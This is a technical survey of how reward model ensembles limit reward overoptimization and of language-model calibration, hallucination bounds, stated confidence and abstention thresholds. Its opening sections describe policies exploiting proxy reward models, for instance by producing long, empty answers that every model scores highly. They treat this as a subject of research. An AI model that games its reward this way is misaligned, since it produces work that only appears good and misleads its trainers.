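*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. It compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for the variance. Suppose four reward models score one answer 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, 4 to 3, but the second ranks higher by the lowest score, 2.8 to 1, and by the mean minus the variance, 2.98 to 1.

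In experiments with gold and proxy models, almost every ensemble did better than a single reward model. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but stopping it completely also required a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point.

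Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, in which one network has three final layers that each produce a score. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, and both did better than a single one. The three final layers share a hidden state, so they can weight its features differently, but none can use a feature that is missing from it. The similar results may mean that the separate models did not differ much in useful ways either.

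The reward models in an ensemble often start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same preferences. If the people who ranked the answers usually preferred longer ones, every model can learn to reward length. All four models might then give a long, empty answer a score of 5. Its mean and minimum are both 5 and its variance is zero, so it beats both answers in the earlier example under all three rules. The KL penalty can still discourage such an answer if it was improbable before training, because the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between the reward models. However, it discourages equally improbable good answers just as much.

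## How well language models' answer probabilities match their accuracy

Pretraining gives a language model cleaner feedback than bootstrapping gives a value function, because the training text always supplies the actual next token. In theory this produces accurate probabilities, and for base models it mostly does. Post-training often makes the probabilities less accurate, though this is sometimes easy to reverse.

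### Why log loss favours calibration

Pretraining minimises the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is "the" 60% of the time. If we count only whether the next token is "the", the average loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.673. At p = 0.7 it is 0.696. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest at the true probability.

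No real model finds the true probability in every context, but calibration requires much less. If a token follows in only 60% of the cases where a model gives it a probability of 70%, replacing 70% with 60% would lower the average loss on those cases by 0.023, without any further knowledge of language. If training could have made this simple adjustment and didn't, the model has not minimised its loss.

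Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a short derivation for whole texts. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities again sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

p̂(T) − p(T),

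where p̂(T) is the share of the model's own output that falls in T and p(T) is the share of real text that does. If these are 70% and 60%, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. The slope is zero only when the two shares match.

A model can pass calibration tests and still be useless. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly generate gibberish.

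### From tokens to meanings

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, so its token probabilities are its answer probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that these are often well calibrated. Answer probabilities are harder to measure on open-ended questions, because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer.

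Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether calibration extends to the meaning of an answer. They group all the texts a model could produce by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group:

π(k) = Σ p(z | question), summed over every answer z with meaning k.

The largest of these sums is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if the most probable meaning is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

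They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if its loss can't be lowered by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top meaning by the same factor. The factor may depend only on the semantic confidence. For example, a factor of 0.64 lowers a confidence of 70% to 60%, since it reduces the odds from 7:3 to 6:4.

It is less certain whether pretraining finds such adjustments. A language model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has settled on a wording. This requires an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small addition to the network can make the adjustment if these estimates are available throughout the answer. They then assume that pretraining makes every improvement that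 is easy to learn, which is plausible and has partial theoretical support but no complete proof.

The model has to estimate its own behaviour. It could predict that it will answer "Paris" seven times in ten without any information about whether Paris is right. Training on the log loss then adjusts that 70% until it matches how often such answers are right in the training text.

The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, which do not minimise the log loss. Calibration may also fail when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought), because it usually cannot predict its conclusion.

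### Tests of semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, and in most tests a second language model grouped the answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a single phrase or a full sentence. These included models with fewer than a billion parameters, which get many more questions wrong. One of the datasets, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models. Good calibration on SimpleQA suggests that base models give low probabilities to answers to difficult questions, at least when the questions are of an ordinary kind.

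Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics, which broke their calibration. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the semantic confidence is only 60%. If every problem went this way, accuracy would be 100% at a confidence of 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed explanation more directly on five Qwen2.5 base models. For each model, they trained a small add-on network to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict also tended to be better calibrated. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the explanation in a test that could have contradicted it.

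The theory covers questions like those in the pretraining data. Strictly, it requires the model to have minimised its loss on each type of question separately, which Nakkiran and colleagues assume holds if the type makes up a reasonable share of the training text. Trivia and school mathematics surely do. If a type of question hardly appears in that text, a model can be as overconfident on it as the image classifiers were on blurred photographs.

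### Effects of post-training

In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the model was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning than before it. Kalai and Vempala reprint the two calibration curves.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to separate the effects of two kinds of post-training. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version that also had preference training was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because preference training, unlike fine-tuning on examples, doesn't use the log loss. Across their other tests, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

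A model can become more overconfident while its probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions. The models' mean probability for their chosen option, minus their accuracy, was on average 0.093 higher after preference training than after the earlier stage of fine-tuning on examples. Accuracy fell by only 0.005. Moon then corrected each model's probabilities by fitting a single temperature, as Guo and colleagues did for image classifiers. Afterwards, calibration error differed between the two stages by at most 0.015 and AUROC by at most 0.016.

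Preference training therefore mostly sharpened the probabilities. For example, if a model gives four options 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, squaring and rescaling these numbers gives 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. The model still chooses the same option, and a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities. According to Moon, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers tuned a single temperature.

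Moon's four model families share much of their training data and methods, so their results are not independent confirmations. Other results from 2026 are also mixed. Moon cites one study in which confident errors grew over the stages of Tülu 3's post-training, and two in which later training made confidence more useful in some cases and less useful in others.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Post-training improved both calibration and AUROC in the Qwen3 family, the only one for which they compared base and post-trained versions.

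However, Tao and colleagues' probability score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the entire response, including a short written explanation, rather than the probability of the answer alone. If a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, the letter of the chosen option, with a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.98. The score mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and the model's doubt about the answer hardly affects it. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which may affect base models more because they have not been trained to follow instructions. Their score is easy to compute for any response, but a result about it does not contradict the finding that post-training distorts answer probabilities.

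### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The model first answers the question. It then gets a new prompt containing the question, its answer, and the lettered options "True" and "False" for whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability of the letter for "True" divided by the total probability of both letters. Moon asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any general preference for the letter A.

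The method avoids the problem of different wordings, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" can both get a high P(True). (A related score, P(IK), estimates whether the model knows the answer before it has proposed one.)

In Moon's tests, P(True) was informative but needed recalibration. The models had to answer 500 short factual questions and got about 47% right on average. Moon used other questions from the same set to fit a rule that converts P(True) into an estimated accuracy, and kept only the answers above a threshold.

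| Estimated accuracy above | Share of answers kept | Share of kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Without recalibration, P(True) was too high. A threshold of 75% on the raw scores kept answers of which fewer than 75% were right.

The recalibration did not always carry over to other questions. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and half from PopQA, which Moon sampled evenly from well-known to obscure subjects. When Moon fitted the conversion rule on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, 29% of the answers passed, and again fewer than 75% of those were right. A rule fitted on PopQA gave probabilities that were too low on TriviaQA. The rule fitted on familiar trivia gave probabilities that were too high for obscure subjects, where a warning is most useful.

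### Semantic entropy

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask a question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy for this purpose. To compute it, sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and find the share p_k of answers in each group k. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

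Suppose that ten answers to a question about a capital city split into seven for Paris, two for Lyon and one for Marseille. Then

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

H would range from 0, if all ten answers agreed, to log 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would give 2.30 even if they all meant Paris. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If the other three answers named three different cities, the semantic confidence would still be 70%, but H would rise to 0.94.

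Semantic entropy works best when a model lacks the knowledge to answer and its replies vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls confabulation. For example, in *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's researchers describe asking a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and getting three different dates, all wrong. Each date forms its own group, so the entropy is log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

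The method misses errors that a model repeats. If the model has learned a popular misconception and gives the same wrong answer ten times, H is 0, just as it is for ten right answers. For a semantically calibrated model, such errors must be rare on average, because nearly all the answers it gives with 100% confidence are right. But this average covers thousands of questions, so the model can still be wrong every time on a particular topic.

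Sharpening can hide uncertainty too. If each city in the example has only one wording, squaring and rescaling the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35, although the model has learned nothing new about capitals. An entropy threshold that works for a base model may therefore be far too high for its post-trained version.

High entropy does not always indicate ignorance either. A model with perfect knowledge would give many different correct answers if asked repeatedly to name any city in France.

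### Facts that appear once

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Suppose a base model's training data contains nothing about a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date has about a 0.3% chance of being right. But a language model writes by sampling from its probabilities, so it will give the reader a single date without its probability, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

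Kalai and Vempala derived a general bound from this idea. They considered a simplified world in which each training document contained at most one fact, and every fact was true. The facts were arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where, so no rule could help a model work out a fact it hadn't seen. The model generated text without a prompt.

The bound depends on how often real text contains facts that are missing from the training data. We can't observe this directly, but we can estimate it by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one document at random from the training set of n documents, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. This is also a good estimate of the chance that a new document will contain an unseen fact.

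If that chance is 50%, a calibrated model must give about 50% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ F₁ − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

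where F₁ is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. Miscalibration here compares how often the model generates pieces of information with how often they occur in real text.

For a million documents, half of which contain a fact that appears nowhere else, F₁ is 0.5 and the last term is 0.007. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would then state falsehoods at least 49% of the time, and one with a miscalibration of 0.05 at least 44% of the time.

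The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It does not apply to facts that appear many times, or to arithmetic and other rule-based matters.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues showed more generally that generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or erroneous. Their result covers prompts and allows the training data to include answers such as "I don't know". They published it in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

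Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier's test examples are half real text and half random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The theorem states that

generation error ≥ 2 · (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the size of the gap p̂(T) − p(T) from the log-loss argument, and T contains the statements above the threshold.

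The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the classifier labels a false statement valid, its error rate rises by 1/(2|E|), the share of test examples that each false statement makes up. But the model gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the generation error.

Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. If these make up 20% of real text, they add 10 percentage points to the classification error. By calibration, the model must also give about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Almost all of that goes to errors, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

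An example with birthdays shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of 80% of the people it will be asked about and guesses uniformly for the other 20%. With prompts, V and E are the sets of right and wrong answers to each question, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The classifier accepts the memorised dates. It rejects every date for the unknown people, because the model gives each one a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. Its error rate is therefore 10%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0, and the bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate of false answers is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

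Kalai and colleagues use this theorem to derive a new version of the once-seen-fact bound. As they summarise it, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a few correction terms, which lower it to 18% for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples and to 8% with one million. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the upper end of this range, so calibration does not force a model's error rate to be much higher than the share of once-seen facts.

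Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem of models making up facts. A calibrated model gives such replies as often as the training text does, which depends on what the writers knew. The writer of an obituary knew the person's date of birth, so a model trained to predict obituaries will supply a date even if it has never seen the right one.

### Limits of the bounds

The bounds do not explain all false statements. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in several places, so few of them should be once-seen facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model can be the cause even when the data are sufficient. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" doesn't affect whether it continues with "her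 mind" or "his mind". Averaged over this sentence and the same one starting with "He", it will choose wrongly at least half the time. Modern models don't make this mistake, but they may store references less reliably than a database would.

*Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that the framework defines a fact as any statement that could occur in the source of the training documents, with no independent notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia. The bound is on statements that the source doesn't contain, true or false. This hardly matters for birthdays or lunches, where almost all such statements are false, but "hallucinating" is a poor description of a model that correctly infers something new.

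Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination is not inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though the model loses some calibration. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluations often discourage reducing hallucination, because they give no credit for abstaining. The lost calibration concerns how well the model predicts text, and its confidence in its answers can still match its accuracy. Suppose the model in the birthday example instead answers "I don't know" about the 20% of people whose birthdays it hasn't memorised, and that the training text would have given a date for all of them. It now makes no errors, but δ is 0.2, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Its confidence in the dates it gives is still perfectly calibrated, because it gives each of them a probability of 100% and they are all right.

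## What language models say about their confidence and when they decline to answer

Chatbot users usually don't see token probabilities, so the easiest way for them to get a confidence score is to ask for one. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, but *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that stated confidence tended to be too high.

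Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, states an average confidence of 80%, and gives its answers an average probability of 95%. Its stated confidence is 20 points too high, but still closer to its accuracy than the answer probability, which is 35 points too high. Post-training often pushes answer probabilities towards the extremes, so stated confidence can easily be better calibrated than answer probabilities that haven't been corrected with temperature scaling.

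Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with corrected answer probabilities. Correcting GPT-4o's probabilities on four-option trivia questions required a temperature of 4.1, which would turn 99% into 75% if there were only two options. After the correction, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.019, compared with 0.217 for GPT-4o's stated numerical confidence. The ECE comparison favours the probabilities because Kumaran did not rescale the stated confidence. The probabilities also had a higher AUROC, 0.74 compared with 0.61, and rescaling the stated confidence would not change its AUROC.

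A confidence score can have a good AUROC even if it ignores the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions with difficulties d spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each answer is right with probability 1 − d. A score that always equals 1 − d has almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83, because right answers are more common on easy questions. But this score depends only on the question, so it stays the same if a model answers "Paris" on one attempt and "Lyon" on the next.

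Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 language models. Most methods gave similar scores when the researchers reworded the prompt or the answer, as they should. But most also often failed to give different scores to answers with different meanings. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend more on how hard the question looks than on how good the answer is.

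### Phrases such as "I think"

In conversation, people tend to say "I think" or "probably" instead of giving a percentage. A model might use these phrases differently from people but still consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 90% confident, readers could learn that this is what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets.

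They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one such phrase per sentence when it was uncertain. They measured the model's confidence in a sentence by sampling K more answers to the same question and having another language model check which ones contradicted the sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / K).

If 2 of 10 answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 80%. A phrase's meaning for a given model and dataset is the average confidence across all the sentences that contain it.

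Within a dataset, these meanings were fairly stable. On new questions, the confidence in a sentence differed from the average for its phrase by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan took the averages from a different dataset, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

One reason may be that models used the same phrase at higher confidence on datasets where they were more accurate. The correlation was positive for all 13 models but ranged from 0.07 to 0.70. "I think" might mean 90% confidence on easy trivia and 60% on hard science questions, so to interpret it, a reader would need to know how hard the subject is for the model.

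The phrases' averages also differed little within a dataset, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean. The phrases' order was more consistent across datasets, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models, but much of that consistency came from the difference between using a phrase and using none. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a phrase, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

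Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence, like semantic entropy, misses mistakes that a model repeats every time. Their prompt also invited the models to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions that lacked a referent, such as "When was he born?" with no earlier mention of anyone. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases. When they guessed instead, they did not flag the guess.

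### Rating an answer and standing by it

Kumaran's main experiment tests what stated confidence predicts. It has three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and Kumaran records the probability of the chosen option.
2. The model sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It uses either a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100.
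3. The model sees the question and its answer once more and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

The prompts for the first two steps don't mention abstaining, so when the model rates its answer, it hasn't been told that it will later have to keep or withdraw it.

Kumaran tested four models without letting them write out their reasoning. The questions were four-option trivia from SimpleQA and harder, ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. AUROC has its usual meaning for correctness. For the model's decision, AUROC is the probability that an answer the model commits to has a higher score than one it withdraws.

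Across both sets of questions, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence on the ten-step scale and 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated answer probabilities. The table shows the trivia results.

| Model | Stated confidence, AUROC for correctness | Stated confidence, AUROC for the decision | Answer probability, AUROC for correctness | Answer probability, AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
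| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted fairly well which answers the model would keep. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the AUROC of stated confidence was a median of 0.13 higher for predicting whether the model would keep an answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. For answer probabilities, the median difference was 0.02, although it was 0.10 or more for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on trivia.

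The decisions to abstain were somewhat sensible, since every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The decisions also depended heavily on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on trivia fell from 72% to 35%. Stated confidence still predicted the decisions better than it predicted correctness.

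### A rival explanation

Stated confidence could still measure correctness even if the AUROC is higher for the decision. A model might estimate its chance of being right, report that estimate, and later abstain whenever the estimate is below some threshold.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at each of four confidence levels, 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, so that it gets 24 of the 40 right. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.76, because some answers given at 90% confidence are wrong and some given at 30% are right. The difference of 0.24 is close to those of the two Gemma models in the table and larger than those of GPT-4o and Qwen 3, even though this model's confidence reflects only its chance of being right.

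To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that a straight line could predict from the answer probability:

stated confidence = a + b · (answer probability) + e.

The residual e is the stated confidence minus the confidence the line predicts. For example, if two answers both have a probability of 70% and the line predicts a stated confidence of 70%, stated confidences of 90% and 50% have residuals of +20 and −20 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflects a readiness to commit to the answer, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

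On the ten-step scale, the residual predicted the decision in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the answer probabilities whatever stated confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). The evidence is uneven, though, since the stated-confidence residual had an AUROC of only 0.54 for the decision with GPT-4o's ten-step ratings on trivia.

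This test works only if noise in the rating doesn't also affect the later decision. It could well affect both if they depend on the same mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model overrates its answers about people with familiar-sounding names. It would state high confidence in those answers and also commit to them, so the effect of familiarity would remain in the residual and predict the decision, even though familiarity is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran describes what the rating and the decision share as readiness to commit, but a shared error would leave the same residual. Kumaran does acknowledge that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. Either way, a user who hears "90%" from one of these models learns more about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

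### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on four sets of questions. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for whether the model answered or declined than for whether its answer was correct. The median difference was 0.16.

For these models, answer probabilities were no longer reliably better than stated confidence at picking out right answers. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could measure both. For Gemini 3 Flash, answer probabilities did better on trivia (AUROC 0.69 versus 0.64), but stated confidence did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions (0.62 versus 0.55).

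By the time a model has finished reasoning, it has usually settled on an answer. The probability of the last token is then close to 100% even if an earlier step was doubtful. Kumaran tried to avoid this on some datasets by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. But on a hard set of graduate-level questions, Gemini often hadn't settled on an answer by that point, and its probabilities were almost useless, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Finding a better measure for reasoning models is an open problem. Their stated confidence often predicts whether an answer is correct as well as their answer probabilities do, though neither predicts it very well.

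### Steering the decision

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's hidden states immediately after its answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A probe trained on these states predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared only after the model had produced an answer.

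A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Kumaran tested whether changing the hidden state would change the decision. This technique, steering, adds a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs. Kumaran took the average hidden state for 100 right answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for 100 right answers with low stated confidence. This gave a vector w, and a similar comparison of high and low answer probabilities gave another. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran removed the overlap:

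w_specific = w − (w · u)u,

where u is the answer-probability vector scaled to length 1.

Kumaran then scaled w_specific to 12% of the hidden state's length and added or subtracted it at the last token of the prompt that asks for the decision. On 200 other questions, pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence raised its abstention rate. Pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate by less, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of the trivia questions without steering. Steering with the part specific to answer probability also changed the rate.

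The steering experiment is stronger evidence than the residuals that something behind stated confidence affects the decision. It does not show that the reported number itself has any effect, since the rating and the decision come from separate prompts. The result also comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar (cosine about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate their effects.

### The delegate game

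Researchers can also test whether a model uses its confidence without asking it to report any. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The model's goal is to maximize the number of questions the team gets right. Its prompt includes earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can judge how good the teammate is.

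Suppose the teammate is right 60% of the time, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest. The model should answer the first half and delegate the others. That would raise its accuracy on the questions it answers from 60% to 90%, while delegating at random would leave it at 60%.

The researchers first had each model answer every question as a baseline. In the game, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by more than chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer questions from SimpleQA. Adding answer options to the SimpleQA questions helped several models that had failed, and removing the options from GPQA hurt many that had succeeded.

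Part of the trouble was that models delegated far too much or too little. Some also changed right answers to wrong ones between the baseline and the game. The researchers therefore computed a correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether its baseline answer was right:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here a is the number of questions that the model answered and had got right in the baseline, and b is the number it answered and had got wrong. c and d are the same counts for the questions it delegated. By this measure, most models did significantly better than chance on all four versions of the questions. The highest score was 0.32. With 50 right and 50 wrong baseline answers, a model would score 0.32 if it answered 33 of the questions it had got right and 17 of those it had got wrong, and delegated the rest.

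The correlation still depends on how willing a model is to answer. A model that chose to answer only ten of the 100 questions, and had got all ten right in the baseline, would score 0.33. A model can therefore get a modest score even when it has a good signal of which questions it will get right, because it declines too often.

A model could also do fairly well without any signal of what it knows. Longer questions or questions about obscure people may be harder for every model, and a model could rely on that difficulty alone, as Xia and colleagues' simulated score does. The researchers tried to correct for some of these cues, and five models (Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model) still did better than chance on all four versions. They acknowledge that cues they missed could account for some of the effect. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

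### Answering only above a stated threshold

In the delegate game, the model has to infer from the teammate's accuracy how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold, t, in the prompt and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. Ordinary tests have t = 0, so a guess can never score lower than "I don't know".

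We can subtract t from all three scores and divide by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer

−t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, an answer the model is 60% confident in earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain even though its answer is more likely right than wrong.

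In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining. On the original scale, the average gain over always abstaining is

(share of questions answered) × (accuracy on those questions − t).

A negative result means the accuracy was below t. The models therefore got fewer than 75% of their answers right when told to answer only if they were more than 75% confident, and fewer than 90% right when the threshold was 90%.

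In other tests, large models also complied only partly. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for errors grew, but their refusals did not match what the scoring required. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

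### More abstention without following the threshold

A model that abstains more when its prompt states a threshold may only be responding to the mention of abstaining. To separate these effects, Moon tested 12 checkpoints, saved from four small open models after each of three stages of post-training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule with different values of t, and half of them also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on 500 short factual questions.

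| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Same, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Same, with the extra line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model that follows the rule would never abstain less as t rises.

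At 93%, the abstention rate had little room to rise. But Phi-4 and three other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had abstention rates between 38% and 66%, and theirs rose by at most 3.4 points. The wording of the rule had a much larger effect. At t = 0.75 and without the extra line, average abstention rates were 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another.

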